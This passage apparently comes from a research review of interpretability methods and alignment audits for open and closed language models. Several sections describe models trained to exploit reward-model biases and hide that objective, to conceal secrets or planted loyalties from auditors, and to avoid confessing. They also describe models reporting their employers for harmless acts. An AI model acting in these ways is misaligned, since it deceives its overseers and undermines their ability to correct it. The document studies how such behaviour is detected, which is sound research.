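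When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the model's reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. It argued that monitoring works only if the company doesn't train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it didn't want to show customers reasoning that might violate them. The Gemini result supports part of this argument. A company whose customers read the reasoning has a motive to train it to look presentable, which could hide the behaviour that monitors look for.

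However, the argument is not a reason to keep outside researchers from seeing the reasoning under an agreement. If a remark is missing from the summary, they can't tell whether it was absent from the reasoning or the second model left it out. They can measure how much reasoning the summary omits only by comparing its length with the number of tokens billed.

### Agents that interview a model

A person can read only a limited number of replies, so researchers now use language models to conduct and grade the interviews. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. The researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the situation requires. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model reads the finished transcripts and scores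 them for behaviour such as deception.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting situations. Some models tried to report their employer's wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. This suggests that they were reacting more to the appearance of wrongdoing than to actual harm. A researcher with a short list of fixed questions would probably not have thought to check for this.

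An agent can explore many more situations than a person, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in situations it never creates. Its findings also depend on the judge. Michaelov and colleagues review automatic ways to score text, from exact matching to language-model judges, and conclude that all are noisy and can fail systematically. The model may also recognise the interview as a test, so its good behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use.

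An agent that interviews a model through an API is also subject to the provider's safeguards. OpenAI runs classifiers on GPT-5.6's output that can block replies about cyberattacks or biology, and acknowledges that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. An agent that investigates dangerous abilities may therefore measure what the classifier blocks rather than what the model can do. Researchers have also run contests between such agents and methods that use a model's internals.

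### Three problems with closed models

The first of three problems that Michaelov and colleagues identify in studying closed models is versioning, meaning that a provider can change a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. They cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor later showed that the original test contained only primes, and that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". The researchers had misread this change in behaviour, which need not reflect a change in mathematical ability. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison.

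Providers still retire models quickly. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 July 2026 for the chat version of GPT-5.1, which it had released the previous November. A study that took eight months to complete and publish could come out after the model was shut down. Researchers can record the model version and date of each experiment, so that readers at least know when a result may no longer apply.

An API gives access to a whole system, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator as well as the model. Outsiders can't tell which part produced a reply, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model without one, so a good score may be weak evidence about the model itself. The provider also chooses how to pick each token from the model's probabilities,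 and usually doesn't disclose the method.

Details of the API can interfere with an experiment. OpenAI changed how its API preserves a model's earlier reasoning when a customer edits the start of a conversation with GPT-6.2. A researcher who edits an early message to see its effect might also change how much of the earlier reasoning the model can use. Anthropic's API silently turns reasoning off for a request if the customer changes certain settings partway through a turn. A researcher who doesn't check whether reasoning was turned off could mistake the effect of losing it for the effect of the new settings.

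The information restriction problem covers the missing probabilities, reasoning and activations. It limits which questions a researcher can ask in the first place, whereas the other two problems make the answers harder to trust. Michaelov and colleagues draw these conclusions for different kinds of research:

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Suitable | Suitable |
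| Produce a solution that others can check | Suitable | Suitable |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Suitable |
| Compare models | Only if the version stays fixed and the other components are known | Suitable |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only with solutions to all three problems | Suitable |
| Explain behaviour from internals | Unsuitable | Sometimes suitable, but may also need training data or code |

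### The case for testing from outside

The three problems come from closed models, but output-only methods also work on open-weight ones. Someone who runs a downloaded model can keep the version fixed, leave out hidden instructions and filters, and read the probability of any token. They can still use LIME, plant cues or have an agent interview the model. If the results are unclear, they can also examine the activations.

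Closed models are still worth testing because hundreds of millions of people use them. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs to test the product its staff will use, with its instructions and filters in place. It doesn't matter for this test which component produced a bad reply. Michaelov and colleagues accept such testing in research on how AI systems affect people, including studies of possible harm. One clear example of harmful behaviour proves that the system can produce it, even if the next version behaves differently.

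Output-only methods also transfer easily between models. A researcher can send the same prompts to a dozen models with different designs, whereas a probe or dictionary must be trained again for each one. Output-only methods can also be cheap. The $20 experiment on a 200-token prompt costs far less than the estimated $3,500 for one large dictionary on Kimi K2, although long conversations and large samples can soon erase the difference.

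Michaelov and colleagues answer that a cheap experiment is of little use if nobody can rely on its conclusions. This is a strong objection to a paper that explains a closed model's behaviour by its size or training, because a hidden instruction might explain it equally well. It is a weaker objection to a test of whether a particular product gave dangerous advice on a particular date. Providers could make stronger conclusions possible without releasing any weights by keeping old versions available for several years, and by offering the language model without the surrounding components, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

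## Were the methods invented where the weights and the computing power were?

Anyone with an API key can vary a prompt, but researchers need access to a model's activations to invent a way to read them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have access to the internals of the strongest models, and they have far more chips than any university. If access and money determine which methods researchers invent, these companies should have demonstrated most new methods first, on large models of their own. The histories of five methods from 2020 to 2026 only partly fit that expectation.

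### The logit lens

GPT-2's last step is to multiply a vector of 1,600 numbers by a matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described in *interpreting GPT* the results of doing the same multiplication partway through the network. Nobody had trained those intermediate vectors to work as predictions, but the results usually made sense. Early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. The predictions then moved towards the final answer, often coming close to it well before the last of the 48 layers.

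The post suggests that this "logit lens" works because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so its numbers keep much the same meaning throughout. It also notes that the lens reveals only part of what the vectors contain. In one test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the prompt. The word did not appear among the top guesses until the last few layers, although the model must have kept some record of it.

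The method needs no training, and readers could try it in an online notebook. It does need weights, and OpenAI had published GPT-2's in full in 2019, so nostalgebraist could invent the method outside the company. In the post's main example, GPT-2 processes the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI offered only through an API. OpenAI's staff could have looked inside either model, and perhaps some did, but nostalgebraist had not seen anyone else make the observation.

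A 2021 update covered models of up to 2.7 billion weights, and later researchers added a trained correction for each layer. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which also turns mid-network activations into words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) describes it as easier to make than an SAE or a natural language autoencoder. So even a company with the resources for more demanding methods still develops ones that need less.

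### Sparse autoencoders

The idea behind SAEs is older than language models. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to explain how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. In 2021 Olshausen, with Yun, Chen and LeCun, applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model. Cunningham and colleagues cite both as forerunners, so it is hard to name a single inventor.

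Interest grew after Anthropic published a theory of superposition in September 2022. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, wanted to know whether anyone could undo superposition. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves, with twice as many features as dimensions. They then trained a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty and found, to their "slight surprise", that it recovered the same features.

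They also tried the method on a small six-layer transformer they had trained on Wikipedia. They had no list of true features to compare with, so they looked for indirect signs that the method had worked. For example, they trained dictionaries of different sizes and measured how well the features in them matched, since two dictionaries are unlikely to agree if both are wrong. The results differed so much from those on artificial data that they couldn't tell whether the method had worked. They published anyway so that others could start sooner.

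Conjecture kept its code private. Outside researchers repeated the artificial-data experiment and shared their own code in *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* (2023), which mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the result. Two groups then applied the method to real language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023.

Cunningham and four colleagues had little money. Most of them worked through EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, or the training programme MATS, and one, Sharkey, had moved to Apollo Research. The cloud company CoreWeave provided EleutherAI with the computing power, OpenAI gave the researchers credits for scoring features, and two of the five had charitable grants. Each training run took under an hour on one GPU, so lack of computing power was not a serious obstacle.

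Anthropic had much more computing power but also chose a tiny model. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They used 8 billion activations, compared with at most 50 million per dictionary in the other study, and found that more data made the features sharper. Training their main dictionary of 4,096 features takes about 2×10¹⁷ operations by the formula 12dmT, or some 20 minutes on an A100 at half its peak speed. Their largest, with 131,072 features, would take under 12 hours. A university group could probably have afforded to train all 90 of their dictionaries.

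Large budgets became necessary at the next stage, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2. It was not obvious beforehand that the method would scale. Emmanuel Ameisen joined Anthropic's interpretability team after *Towards Monosemanticity*. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability* (2025), he recalls doubting that the method would ever work on a real model.

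### Attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features that are active on a token but doesn't show how one leads to another. Cunningham and colleagues had begun to trace these links in Pythia-70M. They picked a feature in the last layer that predicts a closing bracket, then removed the features of the previous layer one at a time to see which had activated it. They repeated this layer by layer to draw a small tree of causes.

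Anthropic published a much more ambitious version in March 2025, with Ameisen as lead author of the methods paper. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features predict the outputs of the MLP layers, and used it in place of those layers. Holding the attention patterns fixed for a given prompt made each feature's effect on every later feature a simple product of known numbers, so the team could calculate all the effects at once. They drew these effects as an attribution graph, added nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and removed features with little influence on the chosen output token. They then tested the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

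They drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. One showed that the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the line that ends with that word. Another showed that the model adds numbers differently from the schoolbook method it describes when asked. Each graph explains only one output token, so a reply of 6,000 tokens would need 6,000 graphs.

Of the five methods, this one best fits the claim that methods were invented where the weights and computing power were. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run it on Haiku, and cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen said, half in jest, that the group had spent "millions" and the work of tens of people to show that Claude plans ahead. But most of the components were already public, and outsiders could have combined them on a small open model. Ameisen argues that "having the research idea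 is not the hardest part" and that fast, careful engineering matters more. Once the team had built its software, it could produce a graph for a new prompt in minutes.

About two months after the papers came out, Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, released open tools that draw these graphs for small open-weight models such as Gemma 2 2B. In the interview, Ameisen encouraged newcomers to use models that fit on a laptop.

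### Models trained to be readable

A researcher can train a model that is less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. Anthropic tried this before it settled on SAEs. Bricken and colleagues describe training models in which few neurons were active at a time, in some cases only one. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things, for a reason that a small calculation shows.

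Suppose a text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings.

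Anthropic had expected such models to perform worse and would have accepted that for the sake of research. It gave up the approach because the neurons remained hard to interpret, a reason unrelated to access or cost.

OpenAI tried limiting the connections between neurons instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string, they then looked for the smallest set of components that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

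The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

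Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. GPUs are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The training method also computes a gradient for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion entries to store and update. Gao and colleagues have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They are also testing "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

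OpenAI's access to closed models gave it no advantage in this work, because the method requires training a new model, and a small one is enough to demonstrate it. Others have built on the released models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines one of them, along with a small sparse model trained on simple stories, and concludes that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually. The same was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

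### Natural language autoencoders

A person or another model has to interpret SAE features, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method. Anthropic uses three copies of one language model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations, a verbalizer describes them, and a reconstructor rebuilds them from the descriptions.

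The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. In the prompt is a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's usual starting vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of the original. Training tries to minimise

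L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, R(z) is the reconstruction, and E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. To make results comparable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation h̄, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

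This objective doesn't require readable text. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments some runs produced gibberish even as the FVE rose. Ordinary copies of the model are also a poor starting point, because they have never received a mid-network activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

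The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass backwards through text, which consists of separate tokens rather than numbers that can change slightly. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write those that led to better reconstructions. A penalty discourages it from drifting into unnatural text. The reconstructor learns at the same time, by ordinary training on the verbalizer's descriptions. The final versions reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Progress is roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last.

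To test whether the descriptions captured something that affects the model's output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rabbit rhyme, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited a description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. But the style of Claude's warm-start answers persists to the end of training, and the researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

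For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. At $3 per GPU-hour, those 576 GPU-hours would cost about $1,700, excluding the warm start, failed runs and salaries. That is roughly half the estimate for a million-feature dictionary on one layer of Kimi K2. After training, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider roughly the practical limit.

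Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a similar design in 2023, before Anthropic developed its own. They called it a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while in the company's fellowship programme for outside researchers, and Roger advised early in the project. According to a commenter on a forum post, the fellows were working on it in mid-2025. The paper mentions early experiments on Gemma-3-27B, so at least part of the development did not depend on a closed model. Anthropic then applied the method to four Claude models and used it in safety tests of two of them, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, before their release.

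Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. It uses Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and trains small sets of added weights instead of full copies of the model. After initial training on about 50,000 examples, Chalnev ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, generating four descriptions of at most 128 tokens for each activation. If each step covered 32 activations, the run generated at most 65 million tokens, which one rented GPU could probably handle in a few days.

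In 95.7% of cases, the descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from a thousand. But they were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. On arithmetic problems, the decoder tended to write numbers such as 5 or 12 whatever the answer was, while a linear probe on the same activations found the first digit every time on problems of medium difficulty. Chalnev concluded that a probe is better if you already know what you want to ask. The smaller budget was enough to invent the method, though perhaps not enough to make it useful.

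### Rival explanations

| Method | First demonstration | Model | Later scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | A blogger, 2020 | GPT-2, downloaded | Outsiders, on larger open models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Conjecture, 2022, with forerunners | Artificial data and a small self-trained model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Attribution graphs | Anthropic, 2025, with a small forerunner | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic; open tools for small models |
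| Weight-sparse transformers | OpenAI, 2025 | Small models trained from scratch | None so far |
| Natural language autoencoders | An Anthropic fellow, about 2025; Chalnev | Early work included Gemma-3-27B; Qwen3-8B | Anthropic, up to Claude Mythos Preview |

All the inventors could see inside the models they used, but only the Anthropic team behind attribution graphs clearly needed a closed model or a very large budget, and only because it chose to work on Haiku. The companies still appear in most rows, which could have several explanations besides access and computing power. Their advantage is much clearer in the last column.

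In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, proposed that some ideas succeed because they suit the chips and software of their time, whatever their merits. Neural networks, for example, did badly for decades until researchers ran them on GPUs, chips designed for video games. If this also happens in interpretability, successful methods should rely on the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do well.

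SAEs fit this prediction. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning algorithms and chose the autoencoder partly because it scales easily to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that the stronger algorithms might recover information that the model itself can't use. Weight-sparse transformers are the clearest losers in the hardware lottery so far, since their scattered zeros waste most of a GPU's work. NLAs may have benefited from the tools for reinforcement learning on language models that companies had by then built to train their chatbots, which could partly explain why the 2023 proposal had to wait. However, the hardware lottery affects rich and poor groups alike, so it can help explain which ideas succeed but not who has them.

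If scientific merit decides which methods researchers use, separate groups should arrive at the same good ideas, and rich companies should drop bad ones. Both happened. Several groups took up SAEs within a year, and Chalnev and Anthropic arrived at similar designs with very different budgets. Anthropic abandoned its models with few active neurons, and Google DeepMind later gave SAE research a lower priority. But groups can also converge because they read the same papers. Conjecture was responding directly to Anthropic's theory of superposition, and Chalnev and Anthropic both knew of earlier research on training models to answer questions about activations.

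Companies also hire people who have already invented something. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the 2023 SAE paper, later joined Anthropic and worked on its probes for dangerous requests. Subhash Kantamneni tested SAE probes on open models before joining Anthropic, where he helped lead the work on NLAs. Ameisen recalls a team meeting where everyone said they had joined at least partly because of the team's published papers. A count by employer would credit Anthropic with everything these people do now, although they may have brought some of their ideas with them. The fellowship programme makes such counts even less reliable, because it brings in outsiders temporarily and gives them Anthropic's support.

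Commercial needs explain the later stages of the methods' development better than they explain the inventions. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic wanted to know why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLAs helped trace the problem to faulty training data. A company with a model to release has good reason to pay for such a method. But one-layer transformers aren't sold as products, and OpenAI doesn't expect weight-sparse models to compete with the models it sells.

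Differences in where and whether people publish also distort the record. The logit lens, Conjecture's SAEs and Chalnev's decoder all first appeared as forum posts. A survey of conference papers would miss them, and would probably date SAEs for language models to 2023 and credit Cunningham's group or Anthropic. Companies may also have invented methods that they never described in public. Anthropic, however, has a motive to publish its interpretability work, because it wants more people to enter the field. It puts a lot of effort into presentation, including diagrams that researchers arrange by hand, and this may make its contributions more visible than a blogger's.

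Following individual researchers could help separate these explanations. If someone starts inventing different kinds of methods after joining a company, that points to access or computing power. If their ideas stay much the same and only the models get bigger, hiring is the better explanation. Kantamneni moved from testing SAEs on Gemma to training NLAs on Claude, which looks like the first pattern. This is weak evidence, because it is only one career and the field's interests also changed during that time.

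### Methods that nobody tried

The comparison is biased because all five methods are ones that became well known. Outsiders could demonstrate only what they had the computing power and model access to run, so their inventions naturally work on small models. If a method works only on a very capable model, outsiders without one may never have thought of it, or may have tried it on a small model, seen it fail and moved on. Computing power may therefore limit what people invent, even though the known inventions needed little of it.

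NLAs may come close to being such a method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think they work partly because language models already have some ability to put their own activations into words. If that ability is weaker in smaller models, someone who tested the idea on GPT-2 might have concluded it was worthless. Chalnev's mixed results on an 8-billion-weight model are consistent with this, though the shorter training could also explain them.

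An idea like Roger and Greenblatt's Consistency Lens can easily go unnoticed. The NLA paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements, and probably would not have mentioned it at all if Anthropic had never built something similar. Failed experiments are almost as hard to find. Bricken and colleagues describe Anthropic's unsuccessful models in a few paragraphs of a paper about a different method.

Some of the missing evidence may still exist in research proposals, rejected grant applications and requests for computing time. A historian could compare what researchers wanted to build in 2022 or 2023 with what they built, and ask those who gave up what stopped them.

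## Do researchers with deeper access find more?

Researchers needed a model's activations to invent the logit lens, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), but these methods don't necessarily reveal problems that careful prompting would miss. Whether they do matters most in an audit, where someone investigates a model for faults its developer may not know about. To measure the difference these methods make, researchers have trained models to hide a fault or a secret, given auditors different tools, and counted how often the auditors found it.

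### The argument over output-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. Nobody can try every input, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A standard set of tests can therefore miss rare failures and hidden triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

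Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

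Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, and they think it suits AI well. A harmful reply is clear evidence about the system that produced it, while evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. The same test still works after a developer changes training methods, and it doesn't expose trade secrets.

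Cen and Alur accept that outputs can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They propose deciding how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The test starts with a presumption from the law, for instance that a hiring system doesn't discriminate, and someone sets an acceptable error rate. The auditor can then work out what evidence would overturn the presumption.

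Both papers accept that outputs alone are sometimes insufficient. They differ about how often, since Cen and Alur think auditors seldom need access to the whole training pipeline. Both papers argue mainly from principle and earlier research, and direct comparisons between auditors came later.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic set up an "auditing game" around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had trained it to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's replies during reinforcement learning. The training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate or replies lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the Haiku model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why it did so.

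Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without the data failed. That team also had no weights and worked only through an API. Since the other three teams had both weights and data, the game can't show which of the two made the difference. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the one failure.

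People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it instead. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning.

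However, the interpretability tool itself depended on the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. An auditor with only the weights couldn't have trained the SAE that worked. They suggest that an SAE may sometimes be a complicated way of searching its own training text. If so, a test can appear to show the value of reading activations when the useful information came from the data.

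### The same audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained an NLA, which puts activations into words, and an SAE on general text that contained none of the fake documents. They then gave agents different combinations of conversation, SAE, NLA and training-data search. They ran the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original game, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the reports. To win, an agent had to establish in its report that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits.

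Agents with the NLA could find this root cause without access to any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe and the model added chocolate. The NLA's descriptions then mentioned known reward-model biases, most often at the token that opens the model's reply. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

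Agents that could search only the pretraining text also did well. They searched for terms like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and adding the NLA didn't improve their results. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected misbehaviour to come from later training and mostly looked there.

| Test on Anthropic's altered Haiku | What the auditors had | Result |
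|---|---|---|
| Original game | Weights and training data | Three teams out of three succeeded |
| Original game | API only | The one team failed |
| Anthropic's first agents | SAE trained on the fake documents | Could succeed |
| Anthropic's first agents | SAE trained without them | Failed |
| NLA audit | Search of the pretraining text | Did well |
| NLA audit | Conversation and an NLA, no training data | Could succeed |

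The auditors differed between tests, so the success rates aren't comparable. The NLA audit still shows that training data can substitute for internal access, because someone with a search tool for the pretraining text could have solved it without reading any activations. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access more than their argument for white-box access.

Data search had an unusual advantage here, though, because the training text described the hidden objective. A company that gives a model a bad objective by accident is unlikely to have a document describing it. The same documents may also have helped the NLA. Its two halves began as copies of the altered model, which had already learned from the documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA's training drew out that knowledge.

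They also knew which layer to read. Earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so they trained the NLA there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through produced text about some of the model's habits but never about reward models. An auditor who didn't already know about the fault would have had to choose a layer without that earlier finding, or train NLAs at several layers.

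Anthropic used both kinds of access to trace Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data. The NLA's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and staff then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. An outsider with only the activations could have formed the same suspicion but couldn't have checked it against the training data.

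### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench tests many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained half on documents that described the behaviour and half on example conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess, some using only examples of evasive replies and others also using confessions marked as bad.

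An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone.

The three best tools used only the model's text. One, called prefilling, makes the model continue a reply that the auditor has started. Another has the model write the user's next message, and the third has it continue plain text with no chat format. When the agent operated these tools itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. When a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts for each tool, the rate rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for plain text.

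Five of the tools read or changed activations. On average, they helped only with the models that were easiest to audit:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive replies | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Evasive replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Evasive replies and bad examples | −3.5 points |
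| Conversations | Evasive replies and bad examples | −3.8 points |

SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. False confessions could do more damage in a real audit, because the auditor doesn't know whether there is a fault at all. In AuditBench, every model has something to find and wrong guesses aren't penalized.

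Results varied widely from case to case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation and in eight with an SAE, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government. It found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two text-only tools. For another behaviour, uncritical praise for Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue.

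Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. When the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE pointed to the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the same evidence.

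The comparison also favoured the text-only tools in some ways. The agent could give the second model a hint about what to test, but the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always ran on the same 50 prompts. Goodfire had made the SAE for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, so it may have had no feature for some of the new behaviours. AuditBench therefore compares the tools as built, and a white-box tool that let the agent follow up its ideas might do better.

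The best text-only tools aren't available to everyone either. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the conversation-only condition as similar to what most APIs offer. Having the model write the user's message or continue plain text requires control over the chat format. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but many API customers don't. An outside auditor of a closed model could therefore be limited to the conversation-only condition, at 35.5%, even though the method that reached 58.0% doesn't use the model's internals either. A provider could close much of that gap by giving auditors control over the chat format, without revealing any activations.

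### Secrets and hidden abilities

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, without revealing their content. A third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret, with 1,000 prompt-and-reply pairs for the word and gender models and 1,600 for the encoded instructions.

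When the prompts asked for the secret directly, text-only methods worked best. Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" or having it write the user's side of the conversation succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. These methods were much less successful for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, though asking for it in another language helped.

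SAEs and the logit lens also improved the guesses, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations often don't contain it. The internal evidence was more useful on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use its secret to reply. To check that this evidence came from the secret, they applied the same tools to the original models. The guesses didn't improve, except on the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

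Text-only methods do worse when a model's replies reveal little. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Black-box audits did better when a model's written reasoning stated the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. White-box methods helped find the racial biases, but steering made auditors worse at finding those about age. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who used only outputs missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served. Casper and colleagues expected such audits to miss rare, specific behaviour of this kind.

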